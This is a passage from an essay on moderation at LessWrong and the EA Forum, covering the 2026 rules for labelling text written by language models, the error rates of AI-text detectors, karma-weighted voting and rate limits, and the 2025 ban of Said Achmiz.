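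Eight a day is about 240 a month. *Metric-haven (quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong)* gives a figure of 477 published posts a month before a writing residency in late 2025 raised it to 749, and a reader counted 507 for February 2026. So the moderators were probably rejecting about one machine-written post for every two posts they published, plus about 80 comments a month. Raemon gave a higher estimate from memory. He wrote that about 30 new users, sometimes 60, were waiting each morning, and that the moderators rejected more than half of them, probably more than three quarters, for submitting text from a language model. He added that they often put the chore off, so several days' submissions piled up.

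About eight months after his first note, Raemon wrote that submissions had changed. Fewer people claimed to have awakened an AI, and more had a degree in some other subject and had spent months running machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT. Reports of these experiments sounded plausible at a glance but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. In a couple of cases the moderators disagreed among themselves about whether the work was legitimate. Moderators used to be able to dismiss most bad submissions on style within a minute or two, but that was becoming harder.

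### Testimony

In March 2026 LessWrong replaced the policy. The new rules classify text by how it was produced, and text that counts as "LLM output" (LLM stands for large language model) must go in a block labeled with the model's name.

| How the text came about | Labelled block required? |
|---|---|
| A model wrote it | Yes |
| A model wrote it and a person edited it | Yes |
| A person wrote it and a model edited it substantially | Yes |
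| A person wrote it and a model edited it lightly | No |
| A person wrote it, using facts or arguments found with a model's help | No |
| Computer code | No |

The policy defines "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, Habryka explained that editing is light if the model suggests changes to a few scattered sentences, and heavy if it rewrites several sentences in a row or adds paragraphs. Software scores the text outside the blocks in each post for signs of machine writing and automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, which the moderators planned to lower.

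The policy's reasoning comes from the essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony*. People read a post to learn what its author thinks, and they expect to be able to ask about it. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim that a model wrote, the author may have to admit that, on rereading it, they aren't confident at all. The essay also says that language models have no mind behind their words, but LessWrong's moderators didn't want to rely on that. For their purposes, it was enough that the named author hadn't produced the text.

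LessWrong's moderators distrust editing by a model as well as writing by one, because a model that smooths a paragraph may add a qualification or swap a word in a way that changes the claim, and the author may not notice. One moderator also argued that by publishing a post, an author implicitly vouches that each sentence is worth a reader's time, whether or not it expresses a personal opinion.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, objected that the rule treated very different kinds of AI help alike. He dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to a model with samples of his earlier writing, and edits what comes back. By his reading of the rule, he would have had to label several of his most popular posts as machine-written, and readers would have taken the label as advice to skip them. He proposed letting authors declare instead that they stood by a piece as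 fully as if they had written it themselves. A moderator answered that people, including many users with high karma, are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true of their own posts.

The same discussion contains a little evidence for that answer. Another member, who worked much as Nanda does, had finished two thirds of a long series and reported that the results were no worse than his normal writing. He later said that the cleaned-up transcripts had been basically useless and that he was rewriting everything by hand. He mostly blamed his dictation, which hadn't been detailed enough for readers who didn't already understand the subject. But he had misjudged the drafts despite reading them closely enough to defend them in public. This is only one case, and people also misjudge drafts they typed themselves.

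The moderators told Nanda his posts were fine. All four he had linked scored 0.0 on their detector, and Habryka accepted that light editing of dictated text didn't need a label. Other authors who had used a model more heavily but stood by the result could ask the moderators before publication for permission to skip the blocks.

### One rule, two kinds of user

In the March 2026 announcement, the moderators admitted that their ban on AI style had amounted to a ban on using language models for writing, and that they had enforced it "mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on existing users". They added "Bad!" and attributed the difference to choices in how they had set up moderation. The difference could have arisen without anyone intending it, because a moderator has to read a newcomer's first post anyway, while an approved user's post goes straight onto the site and somebody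 would have to choose to challenge it.

In one case, a popular post stayed up, but a moderator told its writer that it was on the edge of what the policy allowed. The moderator expected to reject newcomers whose posts were edited about as lightly, and wanted to be able to tell them, when they pointed to this one, that it had been a borderline case.

The new policy applies the automatic check to approved users as well. But LessWrong has since added a note that it has "closer to a zero-LLM policy" for first-time users, and a note on the 2025 page bars them from including any AI text. The testimony argument can't justify this difference, because readers want to know what an author thinks no matter how long the author has been a member. The moderators' other reasons, which concern trust and workload, do justify more caution with newcomers. Moderators have a few minutes for each newcomer and no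 earlier posts to go by, and Habryka compares a first post to a job application.

The ban is hardest on people who don't write English comfortably. One member, who had scored over 90 on the TOEFL, a standard test of English, complained that the site demanded polished prose while forbidding the tool that would help produce it. A moderator sympathized but refused an exception, because nobody had time to investigate who really needed one and the results were often unpleasant to read anyway. Another non-native speaker disagreed and thought people could simply risk a few grammatical errors. LessWrong has since advised such writers to compose the post in their own language and ask a model for a literal translation with no embellishment, which usually doesn't trigger the detector. The advice doesn't mention first posts, so newcomers who also read the page forbidding all AI text will get conflicting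 instructions.

### A newcomer's letter

In March 2026 a new member took a break from the recommended reading and looked through the rejected posts to learn what was unacceptable. He published his findings in an open letter to the editor. So many posts had been turned down as suspected language-model writing that he inferred suspicion alone was enough to reject a post. Leibo and colleagues describe this process, in which everyone who sees a sanction learns from it.

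He was right about how the moderators treat newcomers. They use one standard message to reject posts that aren't clearly written by a human, so any doubt counts against the writer. But the page shows only rejected posts, so he couldn't learn from it which similar posts had passed or how the moderators treated established members. The people who replied to him disagreed about the norm. One wrote that nobody really minds AI if the writer uses it skilfully and the post is good. Another thought this had been true until then, but that the new policy was about to change it.

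His main objection was that detectors accuse innocent people. He wrote that companies selling them often claim an error rate below 1%, but independent studies often find higher rates, up to 10% or more. Two detectors had given three of his papers scores of 55%, 60% and 70%, although no AI had written or edited any of them. He writes formally when the subject is serious, with a planned structure and plenty of dashes. LessWrong values careful, well-organised argument, so he feared that it would turn away some of its best potential contributors. He cited the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

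A hypothetical example shows why he and the moderators could both feel sure they were right. Suppose 40 newcomers submit a first post and a language model wrote 30 of the posts, which is roughly Raemon's estimate. A detector catches 27 of those 30 and wrongly flags one of the ten human writers. A moderator who checks the 28 rejected posts will find that the detector was right about 27 of them, or 96%. But it has also turned away one in ten of the newcomers who wrote their own posts. That share would fall to one in a hundred if the detector's error rate on human writers were 1%.

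It's hard to say which figure is closer. The letter reports tests of QuillBot and GPTZero, while replies to the March announcement indicate that LessWrong uses a different detector, Pangram. The EA Forum (2026) reported in July that its moderators had used Pangram to settle disputes about disclosure and found it "remarkably accurate". This is encouraging, but it's their impression, and they had no separate way of knowing who had written what. Nanda's scores also suggest that the detector is lenient, since a model had helped substantially with his posts. Another critic of the policy cited a study in which GPTZero gave long human-written essays an average 14.75% chance of machine authorship. That average doesn't show how many of the essays a site would have rejected.

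The strength of the letter's objection depends largely on the threshold for rejection, which the policy doesn't state. The letter's author said he would be comfortable with rejecting a post that scored 95%. If LessWrong's threshold is near that, all three of his papers would have passed and he has little to disagree with. If it is nearer 60%, he has a strong case. LessWrong could roughly estimate how often the detector wrongly flags human writing by running it on first posts from before 2020, when language models couldn't have written them, though the estimate might be too low if the detector's makers trained it on those posts.

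The strongest part of the objection is that mistakes harm newcomers more than established writers. A well-known researcher whose post is flagged can explain how he works, and the moderators will look again. A newcomer can message the moderators too, but they have no reason to recognise the name, and they warned in a draft of their advice to rejected writers that they might not reply. Someone who writes in the formal style that detectors tend to flag would do better to write less like an academic paper. The moderators would probably like that anyway, since they recommend in their rejection notices something short that makes the writer's strongest argument.

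The letter asked for quality control instead of a "purity test". The EA Forum has tried something closer to this, asking authors to disclose their use of AI while still publishing the posts. Some people disclosed trivial uses, while others submitted low-effort generated text and stated that they had substantially edited and endorsed it. In July 2026 the forum therefore began to label posts automatically by their Pangram score. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, a complaint by a daily reader, says that there may be 15 to 20 posts in a day and that the titles alone are tiring. The reader wants to give genuine new users a chance and perhaps an upvote, but a long, complicated post by a stranger usually turns out to be generated and a waste of time to read. Readers who have been disappointed often enough will also skip long posts that newcomers wrote themselves.

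## How karma gives established users more say

Once the moderators let a newcomer's post through, readers judge it by voting, and a user with a lot of karma can move a score much further than a user with little. Scores affect how prominently the site displays a comment, and they can also limit how often its writer may comment.

### What a vote is worth

A single click casts a normal vote, and clicking and holding casts a strong vote. jimrandomh and other LessWrong users maintain a table of what each is worth, and the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page gives the same figures for that site:

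| Voter's karma, at least | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Above 1,000 karma, each doubling adds roughly one point to a user's strong vote, so even the best-known users can't outvote a large crowd alone. They still have much more say than ordinary members. The median respondent to the 2024 census had 89 karma and therefore a strong vote worth 2 points, while a user with 25,000 karma has one worth 10, enough to cancel five of those. The software also gives each new post a strong upvote from its author, so that user's posts start at 10 points and a newcomer's start at 1.

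Users can cast strong votes as often as they like. The LessWrong team introduced them in 2018, hoping that good faith and the small nuisance of holding down the button would keep them rare. One critic replied that this arrangement rewards the least scrupulous users. Another member later pointed out that the more you suspect others of abusing strong votes, the more sense it makes to abuse them yourself.

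Some heavy users use strong votes sparingly. One member, commenting under LessWrong's copy of the table, reported checking six weeks of their own voting and finding strong votes on no more than 1 or 2% of comments. But the same member also reported often using strong votes during community controversies, to vote on the communities' norms. If others do the same, the heaviest votes are cast in arguments about what people may say and how.

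### The separate vote for agreement

Since 2022, LessWrong has let readers vote on a comment in two ways. Readers use the karma vote to show whether they want more comments like it on the site. This vote affects where the comment appears and how much karma its author has. They use the agreement vote to show whether they think the comment is right. The site displays the agreement total beside the karma score but doesn't use it for anything else. Posts have only the karma vote.

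Keeping agreement separate from karma matters because karma increases a user's voting power. If agreement counted towards karma, the easiest way to gain that power would be to write what most people already believed, and users who did this would then have more say over how everyone else's writing was scored. With two votes, a reader can reward a good argument even if they reject its conclusion.

It's hard to tell how well this works. An EA Forum member who plotted the two scores against each other found a strong relationship, but that could partly be because comments with more readers tend to get more votes of both kinds. The LessWrong user bhauth complained that correct but unfamiliar claims attract disagreement, which leads to negative karma. Another user took this to mean that people see the bad agreement score and then downvote too.

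Duncan Sabien, who compiled one of the lists of discourse norms, had wanted a vote on whether a comment was true or false. He found large negative agreement scores more discouraging than ordinary downvotes, because he took them as a sign that he wasn't like the others. The scores can also mislead readers about how many people disagree, since strong votes carry their full weight in agreement voting too. One member saw a comment's agreement score fall to −10 on a single vote.

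### Automatic limits on posting

In 2023 the moderator Raemon designed a set of rate limits that the software applies without anyone having to decide. He had been spending about 20 minutes a day on new and downvoted users, and found it emotionally tiring to work out where to draw the line each time. He explains the limits in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. Some depend on a user's total karma and others on recent karma, which means the net votes on the person's last 20 posts and comments, leaving out their votes for themselves. These were the limits on comments in January 2025, and the page still gave the same figures in August 2026:

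| Condition | Comments allowed |
|---|---|
| Total karma below 5 | 3 a day |
| Total karma −1 or lower | 1 a day |
| Recent karma 1 or lower, total karma below 2,000 | 3 a day |
| Recent karma −1 or lower, at least 3 downvoters | 1 an hour |
| Recent karma −5 or lower, at least 4 downvoters | 1 a day |
| Recent karma −15 or lower, at least 4 downvoters, total karma 500 or lower | 1 every 3 days |
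| Last month's karma −30 or lower, at least 5 downvoters, total karma −1 or lower | 1 a week |

Users with less than 5 total karma are also limited to two posts a week, and those at −1 or lower to one every two weeks. Users with very bad recent scores can be limited to one post every four weeks.

Raemon later added a note that the escalating limits now apply only to users with negative karma, because the site had no measure of downvoting good enough to avoid penalising the wrong people. Several entries in his list still lack this condition, and he admits that his explanation "kinda sucks". An established user with a run of unpopular comments may therefore not know which limits apply. The rules are clearer for newcomers, who start under a limit and face a stricter one if their total karma falls below zero, even if only one person has downvoted them.

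### Six upvotes and one downvote

Suppose a newcomer with zero karma writes a comment. Six other new users give it normal upvotes, worth 6 points in total. Then a user with 5,000 karma gives it a strong downvote, worth −8. The votes add up to −2, and the newcomer can now write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks, although six of the seven people who voted wanted more comments like it.

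If the established user had clicked once instead of holding the button down, the newcomer would have gained 4 points and could still have written three comments a day. The result also depends on how the other established users vote. If two of the six upvoters had more than 1,000 karma, their normal votes would count double and the total would be zero, even with the strong downvote.

The example assumes that the newcomer has written nothing else. It leaves out their upvote on their own comment, but counting it would only raise the total to −1, which triggers the same limit. It also treats the votes as final, though two more upvotes would lift the stricter limit. The order of the votes could matter too, because if the strong downvote came first, the comment would stand at about −8 and some of the six people who liked it might never have seen it.

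Such cases may be rare, since Raemon says people are hesitant to downvote and most comments get no votes at all. He admits that the limit at −1 will sometimes be unfair to people who posted in good faith, and apologises for it, but compares it to getting caught in a spam filter, because the person can try again the next day. The comparison is fair for someone who wanted to leave one remark, but less so for a newcomer in the middle of an argument, who gets one reply a day while the other person can answer as often as they like.

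One user complained that a single person with enough karma could silence opinions they disliked. A moderator answered that a single downvote couldn't limit anyone, because the system requires several downvoters. Some of the limits do have that requirement, but the one at −1 doesn't.

### The case for unequal votes

Czynski (2021), in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, called for LessWrong to abolish weighted voting. A member of the site's team replied that he didn't want most people on the internet to have an equal vote there, and that people who had proved themselves should have more say. He called this a strong bet that the existing culture was healthy and could grow in good directions. As evidence, he named eight writers who had joined the site, earned a reputation by writing excellent posts and gone on to shape its culture. Their success shows that outsiders can gain influence under this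 system, but we can't tell from the list how many equally good writers gave up.

Defenders also argue that weighting votes protects a forum from crowds of outsiders. On Reddit, where everyone's vote counts the same, a post that reaches the site's front page draws in people from outside its own forum, and the most popular items in a forum often have little to do with its subject. Weighting does protect against this. Suppose a newspaper article sends fifty people to LessWrong and they all upvote a post that the regulars consider bad. Seven users with 5,000 karma can outvote them with strong downvotes, by 56 points to 50. This could keep the front page recognisable when many newcomers arrive, as they did in spring 2023, but it would also override newcomers who were right.

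Raemon responds to that worry by arguing that LessWrong's voters like good dissent. He says high-quality comments do well whether or not they agree with the site's consensus, and those that disagree usually get heavily upvoted. Holden Karnofsky's critique of Yudkowsky's institute was for a long time the most upvoted post on the site. Raemon thinks that people who complain of being downvoted for disagreeing have mostly argued badly or repeated old points without answering the standard replies.

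But his own account of weak comments supports part of the objection. He says that low-quality comments usually get some upvotes if they agree with the consensus and some downvotes if they don't. So a newcomer who writes mediocre comments that agree gains karma and eventually a bigger vote, while one who writes equally mediocre comments that disagree may end up under a rate limit. Since most people's first comments anywhere are mediocre, these rules give sceptics less room to learn by making mistakes.

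### Entrenched opinion

Czynski's main objection was that weighted votes make everyone think that well-known people are right. He illustrated this with a party game in which players score by writing the same answers as everyone else. If the prompt is "insect", you should write "spider". Everyone may know that a spider isn't an insect, but they also know that the others will write it. Similarly, he argued, each reader might remember that prominent users can be wrong but assume that everyone else takes the scores as a verdict. Hiding the scores on your own screen doesn't help, because you know other people can still see them.

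Someone asked why weighted voting in particular would make this worse, since readers already know who the prominent users are. Czynski replied that it extends their influence from what they write to everything they vote for. That seems right, but it only does harm if their judgement is no better than other people's, or if their votes bury something valuable. Other members asked for evidence of this, such as a few excellent posts by little-known users with strangely low scores, and he didn't supply any. His broader claim that the site had produced almost nothing of value in five years didn't support his case much either, because bad posts could have many causes.

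Still, he persuaded a member who believed he had been the first to propose weighted voting on LessWrong. The member wrote that he now saw this as a big downside of the system, though not necessarily one that outweighed the benefits, and was embarrassed not to have foreseen it. If he were starting a new forum, he would experiment with having no votes at all.

### The wrong people

Bhauth, who had been rate-limited, offered sarcastic "pro tips" for avoiding it. The first was not to reply to dumb comments on your own post, because a strong downvote from the commenter on each of a few replies can be enough to get you limited. The second was not to write many comments that nobody will vote on, because they push your popular ones out of your last 20. Bhauth's tip for people who get limited anyway was to spend their daily allowance on comments nobody will vote on, to push the unpopular ones out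 too. Another member thought the tips showed that the limits were creating extremely bad incentives.

Raemon reviewed bhauth's recent comments and decided the system probably shouldn't have limited him. He also conceded that requiring several downvoters didn't work as intended, because anyone who writes a lot will collect a few even if most people like their work. For example, a regular might have a recent karma of 5 after three people had each downvoted something they wrote. If any of the three then cast a strong downvote worth 8 points, the regular would fall to −3 and be limited to one comment an hour. Soon afterwards, bhauth reported that his limit was gone, apparently because he had complained.

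He also raised a harder problem. He thought people had downvoted, out of ignorance, a technical claim that he considered straightforward and correct. Raemon accepted that this could happen. Most voters can't assess claims outside their field, so they may mistake a specialist with a surprising result for a crank. Raemon thought that having many cranks around drives away people who do real work, and he knew of no change to the software or the culture that would solve this. Bhauth's reply suggested that universities haven't solved it either.

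Downvotes from people who didn't understand a comment do more harm to newcomers, because someone with a long record can survive a few of them. These downvotes also somewhat weaken the argument for weighting votes by karma, since a user who earned 5,000 karma by writing well about psychology can still cast a vote worth 8 points on a comment about chip design.

### A few voters deep in a thread

The most worrying account of how the weights work in practice is in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (Habryka, 2025), which explains why Habryka was banning a prolific critic from LessWrong for three years. Habryka wrote that a critical question at the top of a comment section usually gets upvotes, because people rarely downvote questions. As the post's author and the critic reply to each other, fewer readers vote at each step. About three levels down, he wrote, almost all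 the votes come from moderators and a very small group of extremely active users.

All of these people have heavy votes. If the moderators don't vote, the author may see all of their own replies voted down while the critic's are voted up. If the moderators do vote, the scores swing wildly. Two strong downvotes from people with 25,000 karma lower a comment's score by 20 points, and its author may think that twenty readers have rejected it. Habryka's point was that authors read these scores as the view of the whole site, just when they most want to know that view.

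He had a stake in this account, since it helped justify a ban that he expected many people to oppose. He also said that he doesn't look at vote data and wasn't confident that this was happening. LessWrong's administrators normally examine individual votes only when they suspect serious abuse, such as mass downvoting or fake accounts. So he inferred which side the active users took from the scores. The general mechanism is more convincing because it requires only that fewer people read that far down and that those who do have more karma than average. It would apply equally to a thread in which the active users all supported the author.

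Habryka didn't know what to do about it. He wrote that one attraction of a ban was that it also takes away the person's votes, but he mentioned limiting how often people can vote as an alternative.

### Evidence from the votes

Early votes can also influence later ones. In 2013 Lev Muchnik and colleagues published *Social Influence Bias*, a randomised experiment on a news site where readers rated one another's comments. A single artificial upvote at the start raised a comment's final rating by about 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting effect, because other readers corrected it. A recent critique of LessWrong's design, *lesswrong shows you social signals before the comment*, cites this experiment and argues that the site should let people read a comment before they see its score. It adds that the effect could be stronger on LessWrong, where a high score also makes a comment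 more visible.

The writer gwern tried a similar experiment on LessWrong itself, described in *LW anchoring experiment*. From a second account, he randomly upvoted or downvoted new posts by eight cooperating authors and left a stock comment explaining the vote, such as "downvoted, not enough math". He recorded the scores a month later. Leaving out one very popular post by Scott Alexander, the two groups differed by about 10 points on average, but there were too few posts to rule out chance. Gwern reported his results in 2013, five years before strong votes existed, so he didn't test the effect of a first vote worth 10 points.

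In the discussion of that critique, Habryka objected to hiding the scores of new posts, even for the first hour, though he was half persuaded that the site should hide the scores of comments under them. When he thinks someone has downvoted a post or comment by accident or in annoyance, he often strongly upvotes it, then removes his vote once others have upvoted it too. He couldn't do this without seeing the score. He says an early fall matters because at −5 the site hides a post by default, even from the page that lists all posts. Using a heavy vote this way is kind and may correct some of the unfairness, but it helps only writers whose work Habryka notices and thinks worth rescuing.

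LessWrong's annual review also offers some evidence on whether karma tracks quality, because members vote again on posts from an earlier year, when they have had time to see which ones lasted. A member calculated a correlation of 0.355 between karma and review votes in the first review, which covered posts from 2018 (1 would be a perfect match). Leaving out one post that voters had marked down because of its author raised the figure to 0.425. These correlations mean that karma accounts for 13 to 18% of the variation in review votes. Another reader noticed that the correlation seemed to weaken above about 150 karma, and suspected that popular posts had attracted upvotes because they were already popular.

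This is a weak result for a number that determines how much power people have, but the comparison probably makes karma look worse than it is. It included only posts that members had nominated, which excluded most of the really bad ones, and karma may be much better at separating bad posts from decent ones than decent ones from excellent ones. The figures also can't show whether weighting the votes helped. Somebody with access to the votes would have to recount them at one point each and check whether the new ranking matched the review more closely. Nobody seems to have published such a recount.

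### The EA Forum's poll

In April 2025, *Poll* (Howard, 2025) asked EA Forum members whether people with more karma should have more powerful votes. Howard's own normal votes were worth 2 points and his strong votes 6. He worried about groupthink because people who share the dominant views get more karma, and with it more power to reward those views. Members answered on a scale from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and many explained their choice.

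Supporters said that people with high karma tend to have good judgement about what belongs on the forum, and that giving their votes more weight saves moderators work. One of them agreed with most of the voters' decisions to push posts below zero. Another compared the system to a market, because influence goes to people with a good record. An opponent pointed out that a Reddit forum about Excel is roughly three times as busy and manages with volunteer moderators. Someone answered that the Excel forum doesn't have to deal with sudden scandals, such as the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to EA causes.

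Several members thought the weights were less of a problem than letting people use strong votes as often as they liked. One gave the example of a comment with nine normal upvotes worth 2 points each and three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7. Three quarters of the voters upvoted it, but its score is −6. The member proposed that the score used for hiding comments should count at most a third of the votes on each side as strong. The comment would then score +5 and stay visible. Others wanted the weights to stop rising at 1,000 karma, or to depend on how many different people had upvoted someone, so that a loyal group couldn't keep making its own members more powerful.

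The most bitter complaint came from a member who had argued on the forum against claims of genetic differences in ability between races. He said his opponents went back and downvoted his older posts, which reduced his voting power as well as his karma. The forum's rules forbid such mass downvoting, and its administrators can check who cast the votes if they suspect abuse. He replied that people who did it on a small scale would never be caught, and that the system gave them a reason to try.

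Twelve of the comments show their writers' positions in the poll, and nine of the twelve leaned towards agreeing that votes should scale with karma. That is too few to say much about the forum, and the member who complained of retaliation had already explained that the result would favour the existing system because people who hate it leave. He had mostly moved to an EA forum on Reddit where every vote counts the same, which he described as "fine". Another member thought the discussion there was not great, but couldn't tell whether this was due to the equal votes or to having fewer serious effective altruists.

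## The dispute over Said Achmiz and the duty to answer critics

Habryka made his complaint about heavy voters deep in a thread while explaining his decision to ban one user, Said Achmiz. Achmiz had joined LessWrong in 2010, written more than 4,500 comments and earned about 17,000 karma. People knew him for bluntly asking for definitions and examples, sometimes in a comment that read only "Examples?" He had also helped build two websites, one that hosts the Sequences and another, GreaterWrong, that offers a different way to read LessWrong. In 2023 a moderator wrote that nobody outside Lightcone and Yudkowsky's institute had done more to keep LessWrong and the Sequences alive.

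On 22 August 2025 Habryka banned Said Achmiz for three years. The two had argued for most of a decade about how critics should behave, and above all whether people who publish a post owe their critics an answer.

### Eight years of warnings

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka traces the trouble to 2017. Achmiz had written that a reasoning technique's origin at the Center for Applied Rationality was "an anti-endorsement", and a moderator told him to change his manner or be banned. He replied that the tact they wanted would be a greater burden than the site was worth to him, so he would rather stop taking part. But he stayed, and the moderators didn't ban him.

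In 2018 the moderators officially warned Achmiz that they would suspend him for a month if he again drew a writer into a long exchange by asking for a lot of explanation and offering little in return. Around one New Year, Habryka wrote about 40 comments trying to persuade him that his style was bad for the site.

The next crisis came in 2023, when Achmiz clashed with Duncan Sabien, who wrote one of the lists of discourse norms. Sabien had barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts, then published an essay, *Killing Socrates*, that the moderator Raemon considered a thinly veiled attack on Achmiz. Raemon spent about 40 hours on the case in one week. He thought that both men followed the rules but were trying hard to be good members of a different kind of community from the one the moderators wanted. He suspended both until each had negotiated terms, and Achmiz ended up with a limit of three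 comments per post per week for three months.

Raemon also explained why the moderators had found it hard to act. If they rate bad behaviour from 0 to 10 and step in at 3, they never act against someone whose comments are regularly a 2.5, even though the total harm can be large. Anyone who objects to a single comment will seem to be overreacting.

In July 2025 another author barred Achmiz from commenting on his posts. Achmiz and others then called the author a coward on Achmiz's own page of short notes, and an argument began about whether authors should have this power at all. Habryka said he would probably ban Achmiz and asked for counterarguments. By then, four of the threads about Achmiz's conduct totaled about 192,000 words, and Habryka estimated that he had spent around a hundred hours on the problem in almost every year since 2018.

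### The case for the ban

Habryka starts by describing how authors experience Achmiz's questions. An author gets a comment that looks like an innocent request, or hints that they have done something wrong. They write a long answer, Achmiz replies that it is inadequate, and they try again. When somebody eventually asks what standard he is applying, he says he is only discussing the subject and isn't judging anyone. The author gives up, feels that a lot of people on LessWrong hate them, and probably doesn't post again.

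Authors could in principle ignore Achmiz's questions, but Habryka says that they read the questions as a demand, and that Achmiz meant them that way. In 2020 Achmiz had written that authors always have an obligation to respond to simple requests for clarification, and that one who doesn't "should be interpreted as ignorant". Moderators and authors disagreed with him in that thread, but most people never read it. So an author who had never heard of the dispute could still believe that readers expected an answer. By Bicchieri's definition, this belief helps to sustain a norm even if most readers don't expect one.

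His next premise is that answering takes much longer than asking, by his guess about five times as long if the reply is to satisfy readers. At that rate, six questions that each take four minutes to write would take the author two hours to answer. Critics can also leave the discussion whenever they like without anyone minding. Habryka doesn't think this imbalance matters among people who trust each other, but a hostile critic could use it to wear down almost any author, however good the post.

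Habryka also argues that the hostility is deniable. In a university seminar, people can hear from someone's tone whether a question is curious or meant to expose a mistake, and a person who keeps interrupting with questions that are easy to answer loses standing. A forum has no tone of voice, and its readers come and go. He adds an argument from the economics of crime. If an offence is worth G to the offender and the chance of being caught is p, a penalty C deters it only if:

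p × C > G

If someone has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain to deter them. Habryka concludes that moderators should punish veiled aggression more harshly than open aggression, because they can so rarely prove it. But the formula works only if the people they catch are guilty. Moderators are more likely to misjudge a veiled insult than an open one, so harsher penalties would also do more harm to people who meant no insult by their questions.

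Finally, he says that milder measures had failed. The moderators had asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors must reply. They had encouraged authors to bar him from their own posts, but Achmiz had said that authors who did so deserved to be judged. They had also limited his comments, but after a few better months he went back to criticising authors who barred him.

The milder measures, warnings and limits, seem to have worked for a while before wearing off. Habryka says that nothing changed after the 2018 warning, but the appendix to his own post includes Raemon's recollection, from 2023, that Achmiz had for a couple of years mostly stopped doing what the moderators objected to. Lukas Gloor, a critic of Achmiz's style, reported a year after the 2023 dispute that he had liked several of Achmiz's comments since then and couldn't remember any that bothered him. But the moderators still faced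 the prospect of repeating these measures indefinitely.

### Sneering and mutual praise

Habryka thinks the argument became so heated because people feared two different futures for the site. He calls these futures "attractors", meaning states that a community tends to slide into.

In the "sneer attractor", people gather to mock others. They never say exactly what is wrong with their target, so each reader can fill in a different complaint and everyone seems to agree. They aren't building anything together and don't depend on each other, so nobody needs the criticism to be useful. His example is the Reddit forum SneerClub. If LessWrong became like this, he would expect people to stop posting new ideas until little was left except complaints about the community.

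In the "LinkedIn attractor", people protect one another's reputations. They praise each other's work and gain nothing from pointing out its flaws. Habryka describes doctors who band together to refuse a trial that would show which of them are most effective. This harms patients and anyone else outside the arrangement who needs to know whom to trust.

Habryka accepts that Achmiz helped keep LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, which is why many people defended him. But Habryka was more worried about sneering, and thought Achmiz was pushing the site toward it. The description doesn't fit Achmiz very well in one respect, because he would explain his objections at great length if asked, which sneerers avoid doing.

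Habryka drew guidance for later cases from this one. Under this guidance, users are partly responsible for how other people regularly read their comments. An occasional misreading is fine, but a writer can't disclaim a meaning that a substantial share of readers keep finding, especially one that helps the writer in an argument. Moderators may act on the "vibe" of someone's comments even if they can't show which words produced it. People shouldn't try to win arguments by outlasting everyone else. Someone who asks many questions, few of them useful in the moderators' view, is probably doing more harm than good.

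His last piece of guidance is that building useful things for the community makes a ban less likely, and that people who do so "get to be a bit more of a dick, for longer". Achmiz's websites had delayed his ban by several years. This is a sensible way to run a small volunteer project, but it means that two people can write the same comment and face different consequences because of unrelated work.

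### Do authors owe an answer?

Achmiz's position was more moderate than the passage Habryka quoted suggests. On the same day in 2020, he explained that an author needn't reply personally. Someone else could answer, or the author could address the question in a later post. In 2023 he told people to downvote and ignore any comment they thought useless, including his own. Habryka linked to the 2020 clarification in a footnote but didn't describe it.

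Zack M. Davis, a friend of Achmiz and the critic of the label "rationalist discourse", gives a fuller account in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, published in May 2026. Achmiz told him that authors owe answers just as they owe readers honesty about the facts and a fair account of their opponents' views. Readers will rightly think less of authors who habitually fail to answer. A request for an example of something real should be easy to satisfy, and a good post would already have included one.

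Davis also argues that an author's silence makes it more likely that they have no answer, because an author who can't answer will stay silent, while one who can will sometimes reply. He thinks a norm against drawing this conclusion would require people to believe something false.

This is correct, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the author replies. Suppose there is an even chance that an author has an example. If authors with examples reply to 80% of questions, silence raises the probability that this one has none from 50% to 83%. If they are busy and reply to only 10%, silence raises it to just 53%. Most readers don't know how often a given author replies, so treating silence as ignorance is too harsh as a general rule. It would be fairest when applied to regular participants who answer everyone else.

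Even Achmiz's opponents accepted that asking for examples is good practice. When the writer gwern said in 2023 that he would have asked for three examples, Sabien agreed that this was normal and friendly, but he objected when requests that others do the work made up, as he put it, more than 85% of someone's participation.

Habryka had compared Achmiz to a seminar guest who wastes time with questions that are easy to answer. To test this part of the case against him, Achmiz suggested going through all his comments that amounted to "Examples?" and counting how often anyone readily supplied some. If people usually couldn't, he had been finding real gaps. Nobody appears to have published such a count, and it would not show whether the gaps mattered, which many authors disputed.

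Davis thinks the difference in effort is irrelevant. He argues that honest authors should welcome good questions, since they learn something if a question exposes a flaw, and that readers can vote down the bad ones. He sees persistent critics as people who check the work for free.

Benjamin Hoffman, whose 2018 post *Zetetic Explanation* started one of the worst arguments, offers some evidence against this. In *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025), he published emails describing how he had reread the thread and noticed a good comment by someone else. He thought he might have missed its value at the time because Achmiz was taking up his attention. Hoffman agreed with Achmiz that one can filter, but wrote that filtering takes effort and requires prejudging people.

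The two sides also read one of Achmiz's comments in that thread very differently. Hoffman had complained that ordinary teaching doesn't connect with how students live, and that it doesn't resemble the skills in time-travel or Robinson Crusoe stories. Achmiz quoted the two remarks together and added "Hm." Habryka presents this as an implied accusation. Davis reads it as a terse but reasonable point that adventure fiction is an odd model for practical knowledge. They then argued about whether Hoffman's explanation of yeast would enable anyone to make decent cider.

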